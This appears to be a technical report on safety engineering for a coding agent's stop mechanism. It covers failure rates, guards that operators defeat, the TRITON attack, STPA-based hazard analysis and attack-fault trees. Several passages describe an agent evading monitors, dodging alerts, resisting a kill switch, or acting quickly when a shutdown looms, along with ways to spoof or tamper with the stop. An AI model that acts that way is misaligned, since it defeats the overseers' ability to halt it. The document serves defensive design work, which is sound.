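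The stronger claim, that expert estimates are no better than random guesses, carries over less well. Brown and Cox prove it only for an adversary who uses the estimates to choose his target. Otherwise they rely on research about political forecasting, which is very different from predicting the behavior of a program that a company can run a thousand times. Their counterexamples show that the formula can fail badly, but not how often.

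Ezell and colleagues are right that an analyst can describe uncertainty about an opponent with probabilities. Brown and Cox do so themselves when they calculate a 40% chance that the attacker turns to plan A. They also say that decision trees or game trees can model the attacker's decisions, and they concede in their reply that the usefulness of PRA depends on how it is done. The remaining dispute is mainly about method. Ezell and colleagues were willing to ask experts directly for the probability of an attack, while Brown and Cox want to derive it from what the attacker might know and want, and to hedge where they can't.

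For the coding agent, *qs* is therefore useful for finding out how much interference a design could tolerate, but much less useful as a forecast. The company does have an advantage over Homeland Security because it can run its agent against its stop mechanism many times and count the outcomes, but it has to repeat the runs whenever the agent or the mechanism changes.

### Machine guards that operators defeat

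Changing the design can raise *q*. Suppose the company tightens the monitor so that *s* falls from 0.25 to 0.10, but the stricter monitor also interrupts so much legitimate work that the agent looks for a way around it three times as often. *q* then rises from 0.02 to 0.06, and *qs* rises from 0.005 to 0.006, which is slightly worse. Factories have had the same problem for decades with people who bypass safeguards that interrupt their work.

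Machines that cut, press or turn metal have protective devices to keep hands away from the moving parts. Many have a door with an interlock, a device that stops the machine when somebody opens the door. *Bypassing and Defeating Protective Devices of Machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) describes a German study of how often people disable such devices and why. Safety inspectors and other specialists filled in 940 questionnaires about metalworking companies. On average, they estimated that people had tampered with 14% of protective devices permanently and another 23% temporarily. Inspectors also documented 202 cases in detail.

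The exact percentages deserve some caution because they are expert estimates, but they are far higher than the failure rates of hardware. If people have permanently disabled 14% of devices, a device picked at random has a PFD of at least 0.14, which is about sixteen times that of the coding agent's single channel and too high even for level 1. No improvement in the quality of the switches would noticeably lower that PFD.

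The operators mostly wanted to get on with their work. According to Lüken and colleagues, tampering was common during setting-up and troubleshooting, when a worker often needs to see the process up close. Some machines could not be used in certain modes unless somebody disabled a safeguard. Tampering made the work faster, often had no consequences for the person who did it, and seemed less dangerous to operators than to inspectors. DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, reported that most of the machines in question were recent and carried the CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets European requirements, so old equipment was not the explanation. In some cases the supplier had explained how to tamper with the machine and provided the tools.

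DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, presented in 2024, reports a second survey, which suggests that the problem has lasted. The 839 respondents estimated that people defeat safeguards on 27.2% of machines overall and on 39.6% in wood and metal processing. These figures don't establish a decline since 2006, because the earlier survey covered protective devices and this one covered machines. It also recruited respondents at trade fairs and through social media, so they may be unusually interested in the subject.

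About 45% of the survey's respondents said that people frequently or permanently defeat movable guards, such as interlocked doors, but only 15% said so of devices such as light barriers, which stop the machine when something breaks a beam. DGUV attributes this difference to light barriers getting in the way less. Respondents put the share of machines affected by tampering at 33% in companies where managers tolerated it, compared with 22.9% elsewhere. Of the companies that tolerated tampering, 36.8% had had an accident because of it, compared with 17.9% of the others. Tolerant companies may be careless in other ways, so tolerance may not account for all of the difference.

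The design response is in ISO 14119, the international standard for interlocks on guards. ISO published the third edition in September 2024, and it covers measures against defeat that a designer can reasonably foresee. In the contents list from DIN, the German standards institute, the clause on defeat starts with designing the machine to minimise the motivation to defeat the interlock, then adds measures that make defeat harder. The reason for this order, according to KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012), is that people often defeat safeguards because the machine offers no safe way to set it up, adjust it or find a fault. Where some incentive remains, IBF Solutions, a consultancy, recommends making defeat take more time or materials, and monitoring the safeguard so that somebody notices if it is defeated.

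The coding agent's company can work in the same order. If the agent keeps running into the network block because its tests need an outside software package, the company can supply an approved copy. This lowers *q* by removing the agent's reason to look for another route. Making the block harder to get around lowers *s*, and detecting the first attempt reduces the number of tries. Removing the reason is often the easiest of these measures. It has no obvious counterpart in the calculation for random faults, because a disk does not fail in order to achieve something. It does little against an opponent whose goal is to remove the protection.

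### An attack on safety controllers

In 2017, attackers broke into the network of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and reached its safety controllers, made by Schneider Electric. These computers are separate from the ones that run the plant, and they act as a stop mechanism by shutting the process down when a reading such as pressure becomes dangerous. The attackers tried to install malware, which researchers later named TRITON, on the controllers. According to a US Department of Justice indictment unsealed in 2022, they designed it to keep the safety system from protecting the plant while everything appeared to work normally.

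The software instead caused a fault, and the safety system shut the plant down, first in June and again in August. The people who examined the equipment after the June shutdown attributed the shutdown to an ordinary technical fault. Investigators found the malicious software only after the August shutdown. The plant lost production, but there was no explosion or gas release.

FireEye, the security company that made the attack public in December 2017, reported that the controllers shut down when a comparison between their redundant processors failed. Equipment meant for random faults helped, but only because the attackers had made a mistake. Redundant processors are supposed to run the same program, so the comparison would have found nothing wrong if the attackers had loaded the same altered program into all of them.

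Draeger and Hahndel describe a 2014 attack on a German steel mill in which the attackers tricked people into giving them access and then changed the control systems. Afterwards, the operators could no longer shut down a blast furnace, and the plant suffered significant damage.

Hänninen and colleagues point out that a product can be approved under the safety standards and still have security weaknesses that could cause an accident, even if the safety work was done well. What those standards call foreseeable misuse includes a machine operator propping open a guard, but not the attack in Saudi Arabia.

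The June shutdown also shows why failure records can be unreliable. If the attackers had corrected their mistake before August, the plant's records would have listed the June shutdown as a technical fault, and an engineer calculating the failure rate λ from those records would have counted the attack as an ordinary equipment failure.

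## Analysing the stop mechanism's hazards without assuming an adversary

Analysts base a hazard analysis on a description of the system, ideally before anyone has built it, so they do not need failure records. In the coding agent's stop mechanism, they can find problems that would matter even if every part worked and the agent never interfered.

Older methods focus on component failures. In a failure modes and effects analysis, engineers ask how each part could fail and what would follow. In a fault tree analysis, they start from an accident and work backwards through the failures that could combine to cause it. Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain in the *STPA Handbook* that such methods treat an accident as a chain of failures, so the natural remedies are better parts, backup parts and barriers that interrupt the chain.

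### Accidents as inadequate control

STPA is based on a different model of accidents, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). According to STAMP, an accident happens when the people and devices controlling a system do not keep it within safe limits. A broken part can cause this, but so can a command that nobody gave, a late warning, or an operator's mistaken belief about what the system was doing.

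Two of the handbook's examples involve stop mechanisms that worked as designed. The Mars Polar Lander's software had to shut down the descent engines at touchdown, which it detected through sensors in the legs. The sensors also normally triggered when the legs unfolded, but this was missing from the software requirements, and the software shut the engines down 40 metres above the surface. In Washington State, a rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. The device disabled cars during a ferry crossing, and the ferry system stopped running until enough tow trucks arrived to pull them off.

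Slides from INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, distinguish "unreliable but not unsafe" from "unsafe but not unreliable". A stop mechanism that always worked half an hour too late would be unsafe but not unreliable.

Leveson and Thomas report that in many comparisons STPA found every scenario the older methods found, plus others, at lower cost. This claim deserves some caution because they developed the method, and the evidence they cite is presentations at MIT's own workshops on it. The four steps are useful for a stop mechanism even if the claim is exaggerated.

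### Losses, hazards and the control structure

The first step is to list the losses that the people affected would find unacceptable, then the hazards that could lead to them. For the coding agent's company, the losses might be damage to data, a leak of source code, and lost working time. STPA uses a narrower definition of a hazard than the everyday one. It is a state of the system that the designers can control and never want to occur, and that will lead to a loss if conditions outside are bad enough. Three hazards will do for the example:

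- **Hazard 1:** The agent, or something it started, keeps making harmful changes.
- **Hazard 2:** Data remains half changed.
- **Hazard 3:** The agent stays halted when there is no reason for it.

"The monitor crashes" is a possible cause of hazard 1, so it does not belong on this list of hazards. Analysts who start with causes tend to stop looking once they have listed the familiar ones. Analysts turn each hazard into a constraint by reversing it, and add what must happen if the constraint is violated. For example, if the agent does start making harmful changes, someone or something must notice and halt it before the damage becomes permanent, though the constraint does not specify how.

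The second step is to draw the *control structure*, a diagram of who controls what, with commands running downwards and feedback running upwards. The company's managers are at the top and set the agent's permissions and the alarm thresholds. The duty engineer is below them and can order a stop. The agent is below the engineer and controls the code repository and the cloud account.

Each controller has a *process model*, meaning its beliefs about whatever it controls, and a way of choosing commands in the light of those beliefs. Analysts can therefore work out what feedback a controller needs by asking what it must know to do its job:

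| The duty engineer's task | What the engineer must know | Feedback in the present design |
|---|---|---|
| Order a stop when changes turn harmful | What the agent is doing now | The monitor's alerts |
| Avoid interrupting a database change halfway | Whether such a change is in progress | None |
| Keep the stop in force until it is safe to lift | Whether any process, credential or scheduled job survives | A check of running processes only |

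The exercise has found two gaps before anyone has analysed a command. Missing feedback can also change how people behave. Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator at the University of Graz whose brake pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted in the real aircraft. The simulator did not show the slight dip of the nose as a plane comes to a halt, so pilots braked harder and for longer. An engineer who gets no confirmation that the agent has stopped might press the button again, or shut down a whole server that other people are using.

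### Four ways a stop command can be unsafe

In the third step, analysts look for circumstances in which each command in the control structure would lead to a hazard. They call each such case an *unsafe control action*. A command can be unsafe because it is missing, causes harm when given, comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or ends too soon or lasts too long.

| Type | Example for the stop command | Hazard |
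|---|---|---|
| Missing | The engineer does not order a stop while the agent is deleting customers' records | 1 |
| Given when harmful | The engineer orders a stop while the agent is halfway through restructuring a database | 2 |
| Badly timed | The engineer orders a stop half an hour after the harmful changes began | 1 |
| Ended too soon | The engineer restores the credentials while a job that the agent scheduled is still waiting | 1 |
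| Kept up too long | The credentials stay revoked for a week after the fault is gone | 3 |

Every entry describes the actual conditions, regardless of what the engineer believes. "The engineer does not order a stop because the agent seems fine" would mix the unsafe command with its cause, which belongs in the fourth step. The order of steps within the halting action also matters, because if it ends the agent's process before revoking the credentials, the supervising software may restart the process with full access.

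The last two rows of the table are easy to miss because Leveson and Thomas apply this type only to commands that have a duration. Ending a process takes a moment, so an analyst who thinks of the stop as "end the process" will leave the rows empty. But a network block lasts until someone lifts it, and the ISO rule keeps an emergency stop in force until a person resets it. The handbook allows the analyst to model a lasting command as two momentary ones, start and stop, provided both are analysed. For the coding agent, the restart command then needs its own row, because giving it too early is as dangerous as ordering the stop too late.

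### Ninety changes in half an hour

To illustrate a badly timed stop, suppose the agent makes one change every 20 seconds. If the stop comes half an hour after the first harmful change, the agent will have made 90 changes in that time.

Half an hour is a realistic delay. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) cite a post by OpenAI for a delay of about 30 minutes between the end of an interaction and a person's review of what monitoring has flagged in the company's internal coding agents. If the coding agent kept working for an hour after its first harmful change, and the review came half an hour after that, the total would be 270 changes.

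None of this affects the PFD of 0.00053. The company's one-minute limit starts when the engineer gives the command, so a stop that comes half an hour late because the command was late still meets the specification and counts as a success.

A better specification starts from how much damage the company can repair. If it can repair at most ten changes by hand, the agent must be halted within 200 seconds of the first harmful change. Halting may take 60 of those seconds, which leaves 140 for the monitor to raise the alarm and for the engineer to read it and decide. If a person cannot reliably decide in that time, an automatic rule has to make the first decision, or the agent has to have less effect per minute.

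Carlucci and colleagues propose, as the second solution, a constraint that the system should slow the agent down or hold back its output when the agent works faster than its overseers can respond. Limiting the coding agent to ten changes in half an hour would mean slowing it to one every three minutes, a ninth of its normal speed. Holding each change in a queue for half an hour before it takes effect would be less disruptive, because the agent could keep working. The queue works only for changes that can wait, and only if the stop also empties it.

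### Why the right stop doesn't happen

In the fourth step, the analyst writes *loss scenarios*, which explain how each unsafe control action could occur and how a correct command could still fail to take effect. Beginners tend to list single causes, such as "alert delayed", and so miss how causes combine. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) sets out a more formal procedure, meant to help analysts who get stuck and to let reviewers find gaps. As Carlucci and colleagues summarise it, the analyst considers four classes of scenario, which follow a command round the control loop.

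In the first class, the controller has correct information and still acts wrongly. For example, the engineer sees an accurate alert, but the on-call procedure requires a manager's approval and the manager is asleep. In the second, the information is wrong or late, perhaps because the alert is queued behind 200 harmless ones.

The third class covers a correct command that does not get through. The burnt-out network card from the PFD calculation belongs here, so STPA does cover broken parts. Leveson and Thomas describe a less obvious case, in which an aircraft's ventilation system was supposed to clear smoke if a battery malfunctioned. The same malfunction shut down the unit that powered the ventilation, so the valves could not move. Similarly, a runaway coding agent could accidentally block the stop command by flooding the network that carries it. The PFD calculation excludes such cases because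 it assumes that faults and demands occur independently.

In the fourth class, the command arrives but the controlled process does not respond as expected. For example, the main process ends, but a job scheduled for midnight still runs.

Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to help produce about 250 scenarios for their own coding agent, and a second instance of the model to group them into a few dozen types. Several apply directly to a stop mechanism. A credential issued before a change of permissions may still work after it. A halted process may leave files or databases locked to other programs. A shutdown that needs the agent's cooperation can wait indefinitely if the agent has stopped responding. An unnecessary stop loses work and also makes people slower to order or obey the next one.

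### What three methods found in a generic AI laboratory

Carlucci and colleagues analysed a coding agent at an imaginary company that develops frontier AI models and uses them internally to write code. They based the company on public documents, including relevant legislation and the safety frameworks and risk reports of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They count control as lost when people can no longer constrain, audit, reverse or halt an AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm, so a stop that works too late also counts.

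One of their three methods was STECA (System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), a relative of STPA that works from a written description of how a system is meant to operate. The analyst records who may take each action, what the action controls and what feedback comes back. The published documents covered monitoring and access controls in fair detail, but authority much less thoroughly. They mention the ability to pause or restrict a model when confidence in it drops, but Carlucci and colleagues could find no named person or team who holds that power, and no feedback that would prompt the holder to use it. By contrast, an executive can authorise temporary deployment before a full audit is complete.

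The finding covers only what outsiders can verify, so each company may well have such an owner internally. Any company can still ask the same question about its own stop mechanism. The coding agent's duty engineer can order a stop, but somebody also has to decide who orders one when the engineer is unreachable, and who may lift it.

In the STPA part, Carlucci and colleagues single out a late "kill instance" command, which the safety and security team gives after the model has produced harmful output. They trace the lateness to a slow decision procedure and a signal that is delayed or lost on its way to the team. Replacing hardware would fix neither. In their table, the column for commands that end too soon is blank for both kill commands, and none of the seven control actions restarts the agent. The table therefore omits a premature restart, although that is one of the likelier ways for a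 stop to go wrong.

The third method was FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method), which analysts use to look for harm that arises from ordinary variation in how people and machines work. They describe the work as a set of linked activities and ask what happens when several are at the poor end of their normal range at once. Carlucci and colleagues used four main activities: a developer working with the agent, the agent writing code, code integration, and monitoring. The company's policies and permissions shape all four.

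This shared source leads to what they call correlated control drift. Over months, exceptions to the permissions pile up. Someone removes monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and the review requirements stay the same while the volume of code grows. Each decision is reasonable, but all are made under the same pressures and all reduce the margin of safety.

Suppose, for illustration, that four safeguards each miss one harmful change in ten, independently of one another. All four then miss 0.1⁴ of harmful changes, or one in 10,000. If each safeguard loosens until it misses three in ten, all four miss 0.3⁴, or 81 in 10,000. Tripling each safeguard's miss rate therefore makes the combined miss rate 81 times higher. Drift resembles a common-cause failure in this respect, but there is no single event to notice, and a β estimated from equipment failures would not include it.

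A model upgrade can immediately open a similar gap. The monitor's thresholds suit the old model's behaviour, and the new model may be more capable or work differently. The coding agent's company could install an upgrade and find that the stop mechanism no longer suits the agent, even though every component works correctly. This is a reason to retest the mechanism after each change of model.

Carlucci and colleagues also describe how the agent's earlier code gradually becomes the standard for judging its later code, and how reviewers who read the agent's explanation first tend to confirm it.

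The paper gives good reasons to look for these problems but no evidence of how common they are. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that FRAM is meant for observing how people actually work, while public documents describe how companies intend the work to go. They decline to rank their findings because they lack data on frequency and severity. They also accept that other analysts with the same sources would plausibly have drawn a different control structure and found different hazards. Their results are best used as a list of possible hazards to check against a real system.

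### Causes of lost control around the loop

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply the same theory more generally. They examine each part of one simple loop, in which people control a process that contains an AI, to see which properties of AI could cause control to fail. Fillingham worked on both papers, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

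Some of the causes are human. A controller may be too slow to react to an AI and so have to predict what it will do, which is difficult with a complex system. People may also see that they should shut the AI down but be unwilling to, because revenue or an important service depends on it. If the coding agent's company comes to rely on the agent for urgent repairs to its customers' systems, then even with no change to the stop button, the duty engineer will become more reluctant to press it every month.

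Other causes lie in the controller's process model. People may underestimate what the AI can do, or hold beliefs about it that the last update made false. They may also believe that testing has established its goals, when the AI behaved differently under test than it does in use.

Barrett and colleagues use a kill switch as their example of a cause in the AI itself. The AI's goals differ from those its designers intended, and it complies with the switch only when that does not interfere with its own goals. They also describe an AI that understands the system's purpose better than the controller does and ignores a command because obeying would create a hazard. In both cases, the duty engineer would see an agent that does not stop. A stop mechanism that relies on the agent's judgement would therefore need some way to distinguish the two cases. Removing the agent's credentials and network access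 from outside would avoid that need.

Control can also weaken long before it fails. Barrett and colleagues, following Leveson, argue that organisations grow complacent when nothing goes wrong, and that an investigation that removes only an accident's trigger leaves the underlying weaknesses in place. They recommend regular audits and a formal procedure for managing changes.

They limit the analysis to one control loop during operation, leaving out groups of interacting AI agents, malicious people, the development phase and the problem of giving an AI the right goals. They call it "an open question" whether the approach would work for an AI far more capable than people. They suggest that if no effective control structure is possible for such a system, the analysis might at least show designers that they should not build it. Their one demonstration, on a hypothetical intelligence agency that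 uses AI to monitor chats, shows that the framework is usable but not that it finds the hazards that matter.

### When the variation is deliberate

Carlucci and colleagues state an important limit of FRAM, which is that it assumes variation comes from people and systems doing their best in imperfect conditions, not from deliberate optimisation against the controls. An agent that adapted its behaviour to avoid the monitor would violate this assumption. Drift would still weaken the safeguards, but the agent's actions would now depend on where the weak points are, so an analysis of its ordinary variation would underestimate how dangerous those points had become.

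STPA does not rest on this assumption. Leveson and Thomas write that a control structure "does not assume obedience", and that analysts should look for ways each element might behave unexpectedly. The method therefore covers an agent that ignores the stop command, whatever its reasons. The scenarios of Carlucci and colleagues include false feedback, a process that works around a restriction, and one that acts rapidly when it detects that a shutdown is coming. STPA also avoids the probabilities that Cox and Brown objected to, because analysts consider the worst case regardless of its likelihood.

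The fourth step has the same limit in a weaker form. To cover security, analysts following the handbook also consider at each point whether an adversary caused the problem. This lengthens the list of causes but does not show which one an adversary would choose after seeing which ones the designers had addressed, or how one cause might enable another.

The remedy can also depend on the cause. Suppose an alert does not reach the duty engineer. If there are too many alerts, the company can filter them or hire a second engineer. If the agent has learned which actions trigger an alert and avoids them, neither measure helps, although the unsafe control action is the same in both cases. An analyst who stops at the first plausible cause will approve the filter. STPA-Sec, which extends STPA to losses caused on purpose, is meant for the second case.

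## Adding an adversary to the hazard analysis

If the coding agent deletes customers' records and no alert reaches the duty engineer, the company loses the records whether the monitor's server crashed or a dishonest employee switched the monitor off. STPA-Sec builds on this point. Young and Leveson (2013) argue in *Systems thinking for safety and security* that safety and security professionals share the task of preventing losses. A security analysis can therefore begin with the losses, as STPA does, and bring in attackers later.

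### Losses before attackers

Security analysts more often begin with threats. They list possible attackers, estimate what each one wants and can do, trace the likely routes into the system and put barriers across them. *A Novel System-Theoretic Matrix-Based Approach to Analysing Safety and Security* (Liew, Sabaliauskaite et al., 2021) says this works best when analysts understand both the system's assets and the attackers, because they can then find the weak entry points and choose the cheapest way to close them. Few people understand a new kind of system that well. *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (Yu et al., 2021) warns that analysts who start from known threats may overlook new ones.

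Young and Leveson shift attention from the threat to the structure of the system, which allowed the vulnerable state that the threat exploited. One weakness often serves many attackers. Suppose any account on the company's network can switch off the halting action. A thief with a stolen password could do it, and so could an angry employee or a contractor who clicks the wrong button. Restricting the switch to two named accounts makes it harder for all of them, and for attackers nobody has thought of. Yu et al. compare this approach to reinforcing a castle's walls without caring who the enemy is. (The builder would still want to know whether the enemy had ladders or cannon.)

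Starting from losses also helps analysts set priorities. In *A Systems Approach for Eliciting Mission-Centric Security Requirements*, Carter, Bakirtzis and colleagues (2017) applied a modified STPA-Sec to a small reconnaissance drone. The analysis began with a discussion between two commanders, two of the drone's designers and an analyst, who defined failure as not detecting a real threat in the area under observation. This definition lets analysts ignore a weakness that has no effect on the mission. Carter and colleagues also say that any security measure beyond what safe behaviour requires wastes resources. That is too strong for the coding agent's company, which would lose a good deal if somebody copied its source code while everything kept running safely.

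### What changes in each step

STPA-Sec keeps the four steps of STPA and, as Yu et al. describe it, changes little in the first three:

| STPA step | Change in STPA-Sec | In the coding agent example |
|---|---|---|
| List losses and hazards | Analysts list vulnerabilities instead of hazards | Somebody other than the duty engineer can lift a stop |
| Draw the control structure | None | The same managers, engineer and agent |
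| Find unsafe control actions | Only the name changes, to insecure control actions | The engineer restores the credentials while a scheduled job is still waiting |
| Write loss scenarios | Analysts add deliberate causes | Somebody makes the engineer believe that no job is waiting |

A *vulnerability* here is a weakness in the system that can lead to a loss when something outside the system exploits it. The company can reuse its control structure and most of its table of unsafe commands, so the method adds little work, nearly all of it in the last step.

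### A false all-clear

In the third row of the table, the engineer restores the credentials too early. In the accidental version, the final check covers only running processes, so the engineer misses the job, which starts at midnight and continues deleting records.

Now suppose an employee planted the job and wants it to run. He has access to the server that performs the check and alters its report so that the list of remaining activity is always empty. The engineer sees an empty list and restores the credentials, and the job starts at midnight. The unsafe command, the engineer's mistaken belief and the loss are the same as before.

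Adding scheduled jobs to the check prevents the accident but not the sabotage, because the longer check still reports through the server that the employee controls. To guard against the sabotage, the company has to run the check from a machine he cannot change, or compare its result with the cloud provider's own records. He may then try something else, such as posing as the duty engineer and lifting the stop himself. The analyst therefore has to go through the scenario again after each remedy and ask what the employee would do next. The accidental version doesn't need this repeated analysis, because a forgotten job doesn't adapt to the remedy.

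Carter and colleagues describe a similar case for an armed drone. An operator fires while friendly forces are in the target area because the sensors showed it was clear. An attack that cuts off sensor data could produce the same picture as a broken sensor.

### Guide words for deliberate causes

STPA-Sec gives analysts little help in thinking of the employee's tricks. Yu et al. report that Schmittner, Ma and Puschner made this criticism in 2016. Schmittner and his colleagues added security guide words to the standard diagram of a control loop and tried them on the battery management system of a vehicle. Liew and colleagues reproduce the diagram, and four of its guide words suggest deliberate causes for the premature restart:

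| Guide word | Possible cause |
|---|---|
| Tampered feedback | Somebody alters the result of the final check |
| Intentional congestion of the feedback path | Somebody floods the monitor with traffic, so its warning about the job arrives too late |
| Replayed control input | Somebody records a genuine restart command and sends it again |
| Spoofed controller | Somebody poses as the duty engineer and lifts the stop |

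The last two causes are the most useful here, because an analyst who thought only about missing or late information would probably not have found them. But the guide words do not indicate which cause an attacker would prefer. Yu et al. acknowledge that STPA-based methods, including their own, lack a way to rank the scenarios they produce, which a company with 250 scenarios and two engineers needs.

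### Whether the cause matters

SAFE (Systematic Analysis of Faults and Errors), a method from Procter and colleagues, goes further than STPA-Sec in setting aside intent. The analyst starts with the component nearest to the controlled process, asks what would happen if it received a bad input, and then works backwards through the system. Procter and colleagues took seven categories from a 1983 model of a security adversary, and these cover all the ways an input can be wrong. The analyst never has to ask why an input is wrong, since a broken cable and an attacker on the line can deliver the same corrupted message.

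Liew and colleagues agree about the message but object that its cause affects which remedy is best. If no attacker could realistically reach the cable, a more reliable cable may cost less than making an old component filter out forged messages. A designer who thinks only of a "corrupted message" could make the opposite mistake of adding a checksum like Alice's, which does not stop Eve.

Some remedies work for every cause. If the company sets the agent to halt whenever the monitor has been silent for a minute, nobody has to know whether the monitor crashed or an employee switched it off, so the designer can follow SAFE and leave intent out. Elsewhere, designing every input against the worst possible cause is cautious but more expensive. The saving that Liew and colleagues want is legitimate too, but it depends on the claim that no attacker can reach the cable, which a threat model has to support.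 Designers can therefore ignore intent much more easily when searching for unsafe commands than when choosing controls.

### Losses outside the control loop

The coding agent's company listed a leak of source code among its losses. None of the three hazards in its analysis leads to that loss, because they concern harmful changes, half-finished changes and an agent that stays halted too long, and copying a file changes nothing. Critics of STPA-Sec would have predicted this omission. Yu et al. explain that the control structure contains commands and feedback, so analysts tend to miss data that isn't used for control. For example, the monitor's archive records everything the agent read, including source code and perhaps passwords, but the diagram omits it because no command or feedback passes through it.

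STPA-DFSec, a variant of STPA, replaces the control structure with a diagram of data flows. Analysts divide each component into functions, such as "encrypt data" or "transmit data", and ask what would happen if a function did not run, ran wrongly or took too long. The encryption function, for example, might be bypassed and still report success, use a key supplied by an attacker, or take so long that the connection fails. Analysts also link each vulnerability to confidentiality, integrity or availability, the three properties that information security traditionally protects.

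STPA-SafeSec (Friedberg et al., 2017) keeps the control structure and adds a second diagram showing the physical parts that implement it. The analyst maps each safety and security constraint to the parts that could violate it, then begins the detailed security examination with parts that could violate many constraints or important ones. In the coding agent's case, one such part might be a server that carries the alerts, the stop command and the result of the final check. Yu et al. credit the method with covering security problems that don't affect safety, but Liew et al. object that it still omits confidentiality and that the source of its likelihood estimates is unclear. Howard (2019), in *A rigorous tool-supported methodology for assuring the security and safety*, adds that it needs a finished design or an existing system, so it finds security problems late.

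Howard's thesis develops SE-STPA (Security-Enhanced STPA) in three versions. The first, close to ordinary STPA and STPA-Sec, had trouble finding security problems unrelated to safety. In the second, which he tried on a smart electricity meter, he put the security analysis into the last step with the accidental causes. That step became very complicated because the analyst had to consider leftover safety problems and nearly all the security problems at once. The final version has a separate step for describing the adversaries and what each could manipulate. Analysts complete it before they search for causes and check the resulting requirements against a mathematical model of the system.

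In the meter study, the adversaries were a fraudulent customer and an insider. In a later study of several drones, the adversaries ranged from states to curious individuals, and Howard included "unintentional adversaries". That category is useful for a stop mechanism because it covers an agent that is only trying to finish its task, although the phrase is, strictly speaking, a contradiction.

Leveson (2020) proposes one definition that includes both safety and security, and wants security specialists to look beyond protecting information and keeping intruders out, whereas the critics mostly want STPA-Sec to pay more attention to information. Both are right about the coding agent, because a stop mechanism has to keep its commands working and its archive private. The company could start from the control structure and then draw the data flows separately. This would take extra time but fill the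 gap in its list of hazards.

### Comparisons on a boat and a car key

Direct evidence about which of these methods finds more is scarce. Torkildson, Li and Johnsen (2019), in *Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA*, provide some counts. They had already analysed an autonomous boat with STPA and STPA-Sec. The boat, called Revolt, was a three-metre model of a planned cargo ship. They then combined STPA-Sec with five other ways of looking for threats and counted the threats that each combination added:

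| Method added to STPA-Sec | Additional threats |
|---|---|
| Data-flow diagram | 5 |
| Misuse cases (descriptions of how somebody could abuse a function) | 2 |
| Attack tree | 1 |
| Business process diagram | 1 |
| Diagram of social roles and services | 0 |

Most of the five were about missing encryption between the boat's components, which fits the criticism that STPA-Sec overlooks data. They used the business process diagram to identify another threat, a malicious operator who could install a program to record keystrokes and learn the boat's movements and cargo.

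The counts are weak evidence for a ranking. They come from one boat and from analysts who already knew it, and a difference between two threats and one could easily disappear with another team. The paper also gives no total for STPA-Sec alone, so nobody can tell whether five was a large addition.

Torkildson and colleagues also conclude that analysts find more safety risks if they do the security analysis first. Their second analysis found further communications that needed protection, such as messages from the cameras to the controllers. But that analysis followed the first one of the same boat and used a larger data-flow diagram, which included parts with no direct role in steering, such as the 4G connection. The larger diagram or experience from the first analysis could explain the result as well as the order could. A fair test would need separate teams of similar skill, with the same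 documents and amount of time.

Yu et al. compared STPA-Sec with their data-flow version on a system that lets a driver open a car by smartphone. They matched the two methods' scenarios rather than counting them. One STPA-Sec scenario, in which somebody has maliciously changed the phone's software, corresponded to three in the data-flow analysis: a bypassed encryption function, a forged key and an altered algorithm. Conversely, one data-flow scenario could correspond to several STPA-Sec scenarios, because registering, logging in and locking the door all use the same channels. The methods describe the same problems at different levels of detail, so a count would partly have reflected how finely each method divides them. Howard lists a direct comparison of SE-STPA with other methods as future work.

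### Fault trees and attack trees

STPA-Sec produces descriptions, but a company may also want numerical estimates. Engineers have used fault trees for this since the early 1960s, and security specialists adopted a similar diagram, the attack tree, in the 1990s. Both have one unwanted event at the top and simple events, called leaves, at the bottom. An AND gate means that everything below it must happen, and an OR gate means that one event is enough.

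Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues (2021) explain in *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* that fault trees and attack trees differ mainly in what their leaves carry, which is usually probabilities in fault trees and often the cost, effort or skill a step requires in attack trees. A bribe has no failure rate the way a network card does, but an analyst can estimate its price, with some uncertainty, without first predicting whether somebody will decide to attack.

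An OR gate also works differently in an attack tree than in a fault tree. Suppose an attacker can either trick an administrator, with a 0.3 chance of success, or bribe one, with a 0.2 chance. If these were independent faults, the OR gate would give 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.06 = 0.44. In an attack tree it gives 0.3, the larger of the two, because the attacker picks the method more likely to work. The right figure would be 0.44 if the attacker could try one method after the other and the first failure did not warn anybody.

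An *attack-fault tree* combines both kinds of leaf. For the coding agent, the top event is that the stop fails, and an OR gate connects it to two branches:

- **Fault branch:** channel 1 breaks AND channel 2 breaks.
- **Attack branch:** somebody misuses an administrator credential, which can switch off both channels.

The fault branch has a probability of 0.00053, as calculated earlier with common-cause failures. For the attack branch, assume that the attacker must both get the credential and find the setting that switches the stop mechanism off. Finding the setting costs 1,000 euros in time. The attacker can get the credential by tricking an administrator, which costs 2,000 euros, or by bribing one, which costs 20,000. (All these prices are illustrative.) Costs add up at an AND gate, and the attacker takes the cheapest option at an OR gate, so the cheapest attack costs 3,000 euros.

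The tree can now show what different measures would achieve. The company could require a second administrator to approve the change, so that an attacker has to win over two people. Or it could issue physical security keys, which administrators cannot give away over the telephone, so that tricking them no longer works:

| Design | Cheapest attack (euros) |
|---|---|
| One administrator, password | 3,000 |
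| Two administrators, passwords | 5,000 |
| One administrator, physical key | 21,000 |
| Two administrators, physical keys | 41,000 |

The physical key stops an attacker who would spend up to 10,000 euros, but the second administrator alone does not. The fault branch stays at 0.00053 in every row.

### What one number hides

Some methods treat both kinds of leaf alike. Kolb and colleagues discuss component fault trees, which add attacks as ordinary events with probabilities, so existing fault-tree software works without changes. The company could assume that somebody misuses the credential in one demand out of a thousand and add this to the other branch's probability, which gives 0.00053 + 0.001, or about 0.0015.

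This total no longer includes the price of the attack. Issuing physical keys raises that price sevenfold, but the total stays at 0.0015 until somebody guesses how far the 0.001 should fall. The total would also be the same if the two numbers were swapped, although the company would then need better hardware more urgently than better credential protection. Kolb and colleagues make a related objection that nobody can study how safety and security measures affect each other after such a merger.

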